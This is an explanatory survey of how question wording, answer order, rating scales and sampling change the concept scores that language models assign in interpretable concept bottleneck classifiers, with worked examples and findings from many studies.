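# How prompt wording, scoring format and sampling affect concept scores from language models

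## What is a concept score, and how does a language model produce one?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input on a set of named properties that a person can understand, called concepts, and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. This lets anyone see which concepts led to a prediction and how much each one counted. For a restaurant review, the concepts might include food quality, atmosphere and menu variety, and the prediction might be the number of stars the reviewer gave. The design appeals mainly to people in fields such as medicine, law and consumer lending, where decisions often have to come with reasons.

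A concept score is a number that records how much a text shows a concept. Experts used to assign these scores by hand, and the labour involved kept the method from spreading. Large language models can score almost any concept that a person can describe in a few sentences, without hand-labelled texts to learn from. But even when the text stays the same, the score can change with the wording of the question, the answers offered, the method of turning a reply into a number, the version of the model, and chance.

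### The bottleneck and its explanation

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their image tasks was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. A function g maps the image x to ten concept values for clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a function f maps those values to a severity grade. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the image affects the grade only through the ten values.

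A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can therefore correct that one value and recompute the grade. But Koh and colleagues note that editing a concept value is meaningful only if the model's values line up with the true ones. They check this by measuring concept accuracy, which is how well g predicts each concept on cases outside the training data. The condition also applies to someone who only reads the explanation. If the value labelled "bone spur" actually reflected the brightness of the scan, the model might still grade arthritis quite well, provided brightness happened to go with severity, but the stated reason would be false.

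Radiologists had already graded every concept for the x-rays, so the check was easy. Text classifiers built on language models usually have no such labels, because people use them mainly to avoid needing any. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier bottlenecks of this kind for overlooking the uncertainty in a language model's labels and training on them as if all were equally trustworthy.

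### Text Bottleneck Models

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design for text and called it the Text Bottleneck Model. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4 both to propose the concepts and to score them. In the paper's example of how a concept is proposed, a three-star restaurant review reads "Great food and ambiance, but quite limited choices on the menu", and a five-star review praises the food, the atmosphere and the variety of choices. A model that has only the concepts of atmosphere and food quality gives both reviews +1 on each, so it has to predict the same rating for both. Given hard cases like these, GPT-4 proposes a further concept, menu variety, that separates them. The system keeps a new concept if it improves the predictions by a set margin, and goes through 30 such rounds.

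Each concept is a record with six parts: a name, a description, a question for the model to answer, the permitted answers, a guide to what each answer covers, and a map from answers to numbers. For menu variety, the question is "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?" The permitted answers are "wide variety", "low variety", "uncertain" and "not applicable". The map converts "wide variety" to +1, "low variety" to −1, and the other two answers to 0. The review that complains of limited choices should score −1.

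To score a review, the software sends GPT-4 the record and the text. The prompt contains instructions to extract short passages that could support each answer, compare them with the answer guide, and then give a final answer. Ludan and colleagues call this zero-shot measurement because the prompt contains no scored reviews for the concept being measured, although it does include a worked example for a different concept, the build quality of a product. Each call covers several texts to save money. If the reply is not valid JSON (the structured format that the prompt requests), or has no answer listed in the map, the software records a 0. A 0 can therefore mean that the review never mentions the menu, that its evidence is mixed, or that there was a formatting error, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

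The last part of the system is the prediction layer, a linear regression for star ratings or a logistic regression for categories. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, the baseline is 2.8 stars and the weights are 0.6 for food quality, 0.3 for atmosphere and 0.7 for menu variety. The limited-menu review gets 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 3.0 stars, and the five-star review gets 4.4. The weights explain the model as a whole, and the terms in the sum explain each prediction, such as the 0.7 stars the first review lost because of its menu. If GPT-4 had answered "uncertain" about the menu, the prediction would be 3.7 stars and the menu would not be part of the explanation.

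Ludan and colleagues tested complete bottleneck models on 12 datasets, in most cases with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. On three sentiment classification datasets, the models averaged 89.6% accuracy, against 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 trained directly on the task. On fake news, the accuracies were 75.5% and 95.0%. Students from a graduate AI class answered the same concept questions as GPT-4. On restaurant reviews, GPT-4's answers for the median concept matched the students' answers 89% of the time, and the scores had a correlation of 0.81. On fake news, the match was 55% and the correlation 0.32. Both comparisons used the same scoring model and method, so accurate scores in one domain don't guarantee accurate scores in another.

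### Yes/no questions and text embeddings

Variants have followed. One of them, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), notes that many existing methods rely on explicit lists of concepts or on concepts that a language model proposes. The methods differ more in how they produce scores than in where they get their concepts.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, asked a language model a series of yes/no questions about a text and recorded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The results form an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. In their method, QA-Emb, each number is the answer to one question, such as whether the sentence includes dialogue. They used these answers in a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict brain activity in people listening to podcast stories. With 29 questions,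 QA-Emb slightly outperformed an older interpretable method that needed 985 features. They averaged the answers over two small open models and two prompts, which improved the predictions only a little.

To score menu variety with a yes/no question, we might ask the model whether a review describes a varied menu. The review that describes a limited menu would get a no, but so would a review that never mentions the menu. *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)* (Muric, Delay and Minton, 2024) also allows the answer "unknown", which has a value of 0.5.

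Researchers still use yes/no scoring with current models. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) have Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judge each text on ten yes/no features in one call, then fit a logistic regression to the answers. On credit reports written out as text, the regression predicted risk with 69.0% accuracy using the best set of features. The same model reached 50.7%, about chance, when asked to predict risk directly. Butler and colleagues note that their method depends on the scoring model's reliability, because any scoring error enters the classifier's training data.

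CB-LLM, the system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), starts from a sentence embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. If E(x) is the list for the review and E(c) the list for a concept phrase such as "limited menu", the score is the dot product E(c) · E(x), found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means that the phrase and the review are close in meaning. This stage uses no prompt or set of permitted answers.

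Sun and colleagues use the class labels to correct these similarity scores. Each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT proposed it, and its score becomes zero for any text from another class. They then train a neural network layer to reproduce the corrected scores, and the finished classifier uses that layer to score new texts. The correction raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, but it can produce odd training scores for mixed reviews. If ChatGPT proposed "limited menu" for the negative class, a review that is positive overall gets a zero for that concept even if it explicitly complains about the menu.

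The main argument for embeddings is that they take much less time and computation. One of the datasets in Sun and colleagues has 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, which would take about 267 million calls if a language model had to judge each pair separately. Computing embedding scores for that dataset took about 1.6 hours, while labelling just 1,000 texts per dataset with a language model took 8.8 hours. Human raters also rated how well the top-scoring texts for a concept fitted its name, and gave CB-LLM an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the prompted alternative. But that alternative used Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4, so the comparison is a weak test of Text Bottleneck Models in their original form.

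### From next-token probabilities to a score

All the prompted designs rest on one mechanism. A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to a very large logistic regression. The model condenses the text so far into a list of features h, and each possible token i has its own list of weights wᵢ. The probability of token i is then

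P(token i | text so far) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1.

To write a reply, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. For simplicity, suppose each answer is a single token, and that after the menu-variety question the probabilities are 70% for "low variety", 25% for "uncertain" and 5% for "wide variety". In 100 runs, the score will be −1 about 70 times, 0 about 25 times and +1 about 5 times.

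Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every wᵢ · h by the temperature T before taking the exponential. At T = 0.5 the 70% in the example rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 54%. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token, which in principle gives −1 every time.

Few-shot examples are scored texts placed in the prompt to show the model how to answer. One of the two QA-Emb prompts has five, and the other has none. These examples are part of the text so far, so they change h and therefore every probability that follows. Rewording the question or changing the list of answers has the same effect. In the Text Bottleneck Model, so do the extracts and reasoning that GPT-4 writes before its answer, which can differ between runs.

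A concept score can be obtained without sampling an answer from the model. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a bottleneck for recognising hate speech, using adjectives as the concepts. The prompt asks whether an adjective describes the text, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". They used the probability because a sampled yes or no can change when the model is asked the same question again.

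Neither method checks whether the score is correct. Fang and colleagues warn that a language model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label. They suggest thinking of the model as a powerful but imperfect measurement instrument.

### What a score depends on

Ludan and colleagues write the score of a text t on a concept c as s(t, c). A fuller notation would be

s(text, concept; wording, scale, read-out, model version, run)

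An ideal score would depend only on the text and the concept. The terms after the semicolon describe how the score is measured, and any effect they have on the score is error.

| Source of variation | What it covers | Example for menu variety |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Phrasing of the question and answer guide, order of the answers, few-shot examples | "Is the menu limited?" or "How does the review describe the menu?" |
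| Scale | The permitted answers and their numbers | Four answers mapped to −1, 0 and +1, or a rating from 1 to 10 |
| Read-out | The step from the model's output to a number | The answer as written, or its probability |
| Model version | The model and its particular release | GPT-4 as of June 2023, or a successor |
| Run | Chance and technical conditions in one call | "Low variety" on Monday, "uncertain" on Tuesday |

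The designers of these systems knew about some of this. In the prompt they use to tidy up new concepts, Ludan and colleagues warn against leading questions and replace "Is the product expensive?" with a neutral question about how the reviewer describes the cost. Fang and colleagues note that commercial models may change without notice, and that small differences in prompts, settings or computing environment can change the output slightly or even substantially. Much of the list does not apply to CB-LLM, but the phrase that names the concept, the choice of embedding model and the training of the layer that scores new texts still matter.

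Changing a question's wording can also change the concept being scored, although the notation separates the two. The question about menu variety asks about "variety and originality", and a short menu of unusual dishes has originality without variety. Removing "originality" from the question may change such a restaurant's score, and the new score may be correct because the concept has changed slightly.

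### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Validity is how far a score measures the concept it is named after. A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the praise for the food affects how a model rates everything else, so that it answers "wide variety" for the limited-menu review on every run and under every phrasing. The resulting score of +1 would be perfectly reliable but wrong, because the review describes a limited menu.

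Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 datasets of yes/no questions. The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" The texts for which the right answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation. The models said yes to most of them, and accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the models made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. The fake-news classifier of Ludan and colleagues had a similar problem with a concept called "Fact Checking". GPT-4 had no outside sources to consult but still asserted that a text could be fact-checked.

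Accurate predictions don't prove that the scores are valid either, because the prediction layer adapts to whatever scores it gets. If a model had the menu answers exactly backwards, with +1 for limited menus and −1 for varied ones, the regression would arrive at a weight of −0.7 instead of +0.7. Every prediction would stay the same, but the explanation would be that varied menus lower a restaurant's star rating. Real errors are less regular, but the fake-news model classified three quarters of the articles correctly even though its answers for the median concept matched the human ones only slightly more than half the time.

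Poor reliability always reduces validity, since a score that moves between −1 and 0 for the same review cannot be right both times. Reliability is also much easier to test than validity, because anyone can score the same texts twice and compare the results. Testing validity requires an outside standard, usually a set of human answers, and people also disagree with each other. Fang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a near-perfect match from a language model when human annotators agree only moderately.

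## How much does the wording of a question change the score?

A researcher who wants to score reviews for menu variety could phrase the question in many ways, but usually picks one. If a different phrasing would have produced different scores, the scores partly reflect the phrasing. To measure how much, experimenters reword the question while keeping the text, the model and the permitted answers fixed, and count how many answers change. Most of these experiments involve text annotation, models that judge other models' output, or benchmark questions, rather than complete bottleneck models.

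### Five wordings of one question

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of two business models and asked which was more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint. The model could reply only A or B. They used the same two descriptions with five wordings of the question that were meant to be equivalent, ran each wording 20 times at a temperature of 1, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

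In this test, changes in grammar affected the result more than changes in vocabulary. Replacing words with synonyms moved it by 3.23 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Nominalization, which turns verbs into nouns ("likely to succeed" becomes "likelihood of success"), moved it by 16.50 points. The version with restructured clauses differed from the other phrasings by 8.38 to 28.10 points.

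Camuffo and colleagues also deliberately changed the concept, asking which business model was better written. This moved the answers by 12.7 points, which is less than restructuring a sentence could move them.

These are large effects, but they come from a single pair of texts. Running each wording 20 times makes the average for that pair more precise but gives no information about other pairs. If the two business models were close in quality, almost any change to the prompt could have changed which one was chosen, while the same change might have had little effect on a pair further apart in quality. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested far more cases, with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example across 120 tasks and five models. It found that adapting prompts in particular ways, such as changing the forms of words, considerably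 improved the results of many models.

### Interpretive and factual labels

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a measure called inter-prompt reliability, by analogy with the agreement between human raters. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. The first task uses the TREC dataset and sorts 500 questions by the type of answer they expect, such as a person, a number or a description. The second rates 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-level scale of truthfulness. For prompts i and j, the pairwise agreement rate is the share of the N texts that get the same label from both:

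PAR(i, j) = (1/N) Σₓ 1[pᵢ(x) = pⱼ(x)]

where pᵢ(x) is the label that text x gets under prompt i, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reliability is the average over all pairs of prompts, reported with its standard deviation.

On TREC, GPT-4o mini labeled 80.8% of questions correctly with its best prompt, which began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and 54.6% with its worst, which began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6% across prompts. GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time on average, with a standard deviation above 0.1 across pairs of prompts.

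The PolitiFact ratings looked much steadier, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Liu's explanation is that what the model learned during training keeps its answer to a factual question stable however the question is worded. When the model classifies the type of answer a question expects, the boundary between "entity" and "description" depends on the prompt alone, so changing the prompt can move it.

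That is plausible, but the PolitiFact result depends heavily on how Liu measured agreement. Because the six labels have an order, Liu gave partial credit when two labels were close. If the levels are evenly spaced, two prompts whose labels differ by one level on every statement have 80% agreement by this measure and 0% by exact match. When Liu counted only exact matches, pairs of PolitiFact prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of statements, so even the best pair agreed no more often than the average pair did for GPT-4o mini on TREC. Agreement still varied less from pair to pair than on TREC, but rewording changed the PolitiFact labels at least as often as the TREC labels.

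Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, offer a better-controlled comparison. They tested 25 language models as judges on 880 items, giving each judge every item in two wordings and running each wording twice. The repeat is there because a model can disagree with itself on an identical prompt. They calculate the cost of rewording as

ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between two runs of the same wording)

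When judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, rewording the prompt reduced how often they gave the same answer by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with repeating the prompt. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded. The average drop was 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement was factually correct, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the last two drops exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a difference that matters in practice.

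Coherence is the more interpretive label, so its larger drop seems to support Liu, but most of the gap came from the rating scale. A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to differ than a yes/no question does. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points, not far above the 5.7 for factual correctness. Rewording probably does affect interpretive labels somewhat more, and most concepts in a bottleneck are interpretive, but using factual questions helps less than Liu's figures suggest.

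### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define two measures that show which texts are affected. Take Q wordings ρ₁ to ρ_Q of the same question. For a text x, average the probability of each answer y over the wordings:

p(y | x) = (1/Q) Σᵢ p(y | x, ρᵢ)

At temperature zero, where each wording yields one answer, this is simply the share of wordings that produce y. Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, divided by its maximum value for K possible answers:

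S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln K

This measure of sensitivity to wording is 0 if every wording gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. Computing it doesn't require correct labels.

Consistency compares two texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

A value of 1 means the wordings divide the answers in the same proportions for both texts. This measure needs correct labels because we have to know which texts belong together.

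Suppose we ask about menu variety in ten wordings, each allowing the four answers used in the Text Bottleneck Model, for two reviews of restaurants with limited menus. For the first review, seven wordings give "low variety" and three give "uncertain". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives a sensitivity of 0.44. For the second review, nine wordings give "low variety" and one gives "uncertain", so the sensitivity is 0.23. The consistency of the two reviews is 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8.

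Entropy depends on how often each answer occurs, not on its score. A seven-to-three split between "low variety" and "wide variety" also has a sensitivity of 0.44, although the score switches between −1 and +1. So does the same split between "uncertain" and "not applicable", where the score is always 0. The standard deviation of the score across wordings is 0.46 in the original example, 0.92 in the second case and 0 in the third. For a bottleneck, this standard deviation is worth reporting alongside the sensitivity.

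Errica and colleagues tested 30 wordings per task, using language models to write the rephrasings. With a short prompt, Llama 3 70B had an average sensitivity of 0.127 on TREC and 0.018 on CommitmentBank, a dataset with three classes. Mixtral, another open model, had 0.223 on TREC and 0.203 on CommitmentBank. Adding a detailed description of each class lowered Mixtral's sensitivity on CommitmentBank to 0.013, but raised Llama's from 0.157 to 0.213 on a different dataset.

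It also matters whether a new wording shifts all the scores together or changes their order. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how novel language models' output is, reports a separate measure for each, using the mean absolute difference between scores under two wordings and the correlation between the rankings. If a new wording lowered every menu-variety score by the same amount, a prediction layer trained on the new scores could compensate by adjusting its baseline, but it could not correct a change in which restaurants score highest.

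### From early results to current models

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited study, varied only prompt formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. In the most extreme case, accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 80.4%, according to Liu. Many introductions still cite this 76-point gap, but it's a poor guide to current models.

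In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on models from 2024 and 2025. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst variant of each type of alteration.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 | 9.42 |
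| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.87 | 0.77 | 21.61 |
| Added personas or emotional phrases | 1.56 | 4.75 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.00 |

*Drop in accuracy, in percentage points.*

Padding is the closest of these to the early formatting tests, and the two commercial models barely reacted to it. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized language may have made the questions easier. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points in two 7-billion-parameter models, so the method of paraphrasing probably matters too. Average accuracy can also drop by 0.00 while many individual answers change, because the changes cancel out, and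 each of those changes counts in a concept score.

Judge models from 2026 still change their answers when a question is reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 29.8 points for an older Gemini Flash.

Some of the variation in earlier studies came more from the experiments than from the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When the study took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, Gemma 2's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether the written replies were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Gemma 2 had mostly been giving the right answer in a form that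 the first method missed.

The same thing can happen in the Text Bottleneck Model, which turns badly formatted replies into zeros. A wording that leads to more of these replies will change the scores even if the language model's assessment of the menu stays the same. But formatting errors cannot explain the coherence results in *JudgeSense*, where nearly every judge returned a valid rating almost every time.

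Vague prompts also make scores more sensitive to wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts, which barely describe the task, with fuller prompts that state the task and the permitted labels, using ten versions of each on small open models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across the fuller ones. On some text classification datasets, though, the fuller prompts brought no improvement or made the results less stable. The concept records of the Text Bottleneck Model are much more detailed than the minimal prompts, so they should avoid the worst of this problem.

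### Why a paraphrase changes the output

Two paraphrases are different sequences of tokens, so the model condenses them into different lists of features, h₀ and h₁, and computes its next-token probabilities from those. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how far apart the resulting probabilities can be. If the lists are close together, the change in the logarithm of a token's probability is approximately the gradient (how steeply the log probability changes with each feature) multiplied by the difference between the lists. It follows that

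|log P₁ − log P₀| ≤ ‖gradient‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

to the same approximation, where the double bars denote the length of a list, treated as a vector. If the model mapped every paraphrase to nearly the same h, the right-hand side would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter.

Liu and Chu measured both factors at each layer, or successive stage of processing, in 11 small open models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit on the difference rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, in which most layers move pictures of the same class closer together. In most cases, typos pushed the lists furthest apart, followed by formatting errors, then paraphrases. This fits the small effect of paraphrases on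 most models in *Brittlebench*.

A high limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one, so Liu and Chu also intervened directly. They ran one prompt, replaced its features at a chosen layer with those of its paraphrase, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the features a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. A gap of 2.49 means the answer is about 12 times as probable with one wording as with the other, and a gap of 0.73 means it is about twice as probable.

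This is good evidence that these features carry the difference. But it's less surprising than it looks, because copying features from one prompt to the other is bound to make the outputs more alike. The experiment also doesn't show why the paraphrases diverge, or whether they do so in large current models. A distance of 70 is hardly small, and the formula is reliable only for small distances.

A change in wording affects some texts much more than others because the same shift in log odds moves a next-token probability near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a new wording raises the log odds of "low variety" by 1. A probability of 50% becomes 73%, which could easily change the answer, while a probability of 95% becomes 98%, which makes little difference. A review that complains outright about limited choices should therefore get the same score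 under most wordings, but one that mentions a short menu with daily specials may not.

### When the paraphrase changes the question

Paraphrases seldom mean exactly the same thing, though we have assumed so far that they do. One of the hand-written rewordings in *AlienBench* asks for an "organism" where others ask for a "creature", and "organism" arguably covers plants and microbes more readily. Another adds that the creature evolved on its planet. A person might reasonably respond differently to these prompts without being unreliable.

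Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its factuality prompts had reversed the meaning of the answers, so every judge that read the prompt correctly appeared inconsistent.

Ambiguity in the original question can have a similar effect. Errica and colleagues found that the ten TREC questions with the highest sensitivity all asked about dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The correct label was "number", but the prompt didn't mention dates, and a reader could well have chosen another label. After they added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, the share of wordings that gave the correct label rose from 51% to 86% across the ten questions. Much of the apparent instability had come from this gap in the definition, which the model filled differently depending on the wording.

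But rewording also changes answers when the question is unambiguous. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a short list contained a given item, for example whether a set of four card suits contains "North". They used more than 60 million prompts, and no change in phrasing could alter the correct answer. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average, but their errors still depended on details such as whether the question said "include" or "contain". The effect of wording alone was therefore small on this very easy task. It is harder to measure for a concept like menu variety, because the wording helps to define the concept.

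One way to tell the two apart is to check the paraphrases before anyone sees the results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between protecting a living being and protecting an object, used a language model to rewrite 285 prompts. Two other models judged each rewrite independently, and the researchers dropped it if either model found a change in meaning or in the constraints of the task. On the remaining 262, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in behaviour. However, the test compared only overall rates, so individual answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

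Romanou and colleagues used a simpler criterion, that the correct answer must stay the same, and found that 99.8% of the cases they checked preserved all the crucial information. This criterion works for exam questions but not for a concept without an agreed correct score. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording is random variation between runs. *JudgeSense* deals with this by repeating prompts, but nobody independently checked whether its 40 pairs of instructions were equivalent.

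Clarifying the definition and measuring again is probably the most useful test for someone building a bottleneck. If the instability came from ambiguity, as with the dates, it should mostly disappear. Any instability that remains is more likely to be error.

Comparing models also helps show whether a rewording changed the question's meaning. If it did, competent models' scores should move in the same direction on the same texts, as the judges' scores did with the reversed prompt. Hergert and colleagues instead found that some models did better when the question named the set first and others when it named the item first, which a difference in meaning would not easily explain.

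Finally, researchers can give both wordings to human raters. People also answer supposedly equivalent survey questions differently, as Camuffo and colleagues point out, so expecting a language model's scores to stay the same would be too strict. The concern is how much more the model's scores change than human raters' scores do on the same texts.

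## Do the order of answers and the examples in the prompt change the score?

The order of the answers, any scored examples, and any questions about other concepts in the prompt can each change a score, even when the question's wording stays the same. Most of the measurements come from multiple-choice tests and from models that grade other models' answers, and one comes from a psychological questionnaire. None comes from a complete bottleneck model.

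### Position and label

Suppose a prompt lists "A. wide variety" and "B. low variety", and a model picks A more often than the reviews justify. It may favour whatever comes first, or it may favour the letter A. Swapping the two answers doesn't settle the matter, because the answer that moves to the top also takes the letter A. To separate the two causes we have to move the letters as well, which gives four prompts:

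| First line | Second line | Log odds of "low variety" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. wide variety | B. low variety | c − a − p | −0.3 |
| A. low variety | B. wide variety | c + a + p | 1.3 |
| B. wide variety | A. low variety | c + a − p | 0.9 |
| B. low variety | A. wide variety | c − a + p | 0.1 |

In this sketch, c is the contribution of the review itself, a is the preference for the letter A, and p is the preference for first place. The three are assumed to add up. With c = 0.5, a = 0.6 and p = 0.2, the model labels the menu varied under the first prompt and limited under the other three. The average over all four prompts is c. The preference a is half the difference between the average for the prompts where "low variety" has the letter A and the average for those where it has B. The same calculation for first and second place gives p. The first two prompts alone give only the sum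 a + p, not the two values separately.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an answer's letter from the effect of its position in 20 models. On 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In one test they shuffled the letters across the lines, and in another they removed the letters and used the text of the answers instead. For each letter or line, they calculated how often the model chose the correct answer when it was there, then took the standard deviation of the four percentages. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 5.5 with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the imbalance came from the letters.

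The results for other models were less clear-cut. Llama 30B still had a pronounced preference without letters, and the imbalance grew slightly on some tests in two Llama 2 models. For the open models, dropping the letters also meant comparing the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters. This usually lowered accuracy and may explain part of the difference.

Newer models have smaller preferences, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to A in every question of the same exam benchmark, then to B, C and D. The gap between the best and worst accuracy was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.1 for the newer DeepSeek-V4, compared with 27 for Llama 30B in the 2023 study. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged.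 On questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with reasoning. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so these gaps combine preferences for a letter and for a position.

The Text Bottleneck Model uses answers in words, such as "low variety", which should avoid most of the problems with letter labels. Labels are harder to avoid on a rating scale, because the number is also the score.

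### Reordering a rating scale

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts from 1 to 5, with a description of each score in the prompt. They put the five descriptions in ten different orders, chosen so that every score appeared twice in every position. A model unaffected by the order would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B chose the first more often, at 27.8%, and the last 16.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B chose each close to 20% of the time. An instruction to ignore the order made almost no difference.

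Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the order and the labels separately. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset. Each number kept its description, so this test isolates the effect of position. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 37% of the scores. GPT-4o was among the steadiest models, with 20–24% of its scores changing in the order test and 18–20% in the label test. Li, Dou and colleagues did not measure how many scores change when the same prompt runs twice, so a little of this may be variation between runs.

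Scores can change without getting worse. On one dataset, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.615 in the usual order and 0.623 in reverse. The scores that changed were probably borderline.

### A depression questionnaire in reverse

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the answers in the Beck Depression Inventory. Each of its 21 questions offers four statements numbered 0 to 3, for example from "I do not feel sad" to "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it", so the total can range from 0 to 63. In the reversed version, the most severe statement came first, numbered 0, and the mildest came last, numbered 3. Schelb and colleagues converted the answers back by subtracting each number from 3, so a model that chose based only on the content of the statements should have about the same total both times.

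Each question was in a separate prompt, which instructed the model to answer as a person with a particular title and surname. The temperature was 1. Each model gave 5,250 responses in each of the two orders, or 250 completed questionnaires, half under female names and half under male names. The three models gave 31,500 responses in total.

| Model | Original order | Reversed and relabelled |
|---|---|---|
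| Qwen 2.5 72B | Normal | Slightly higher |
| GPT-4o mini | Mild mood disturbance | Significantly lower, in a different severity category |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Moderate depression | Significantly lower, in a different severity category |

*Depression scores after conversion to the original scale.*

The falls suggest that GPT-4o mini and Llama leaned towards the later statements or the higher numbers. We can't tell which, because the number 0 came first in both versions. A third version that reversed the statements but kept each one's original number would have shown which.

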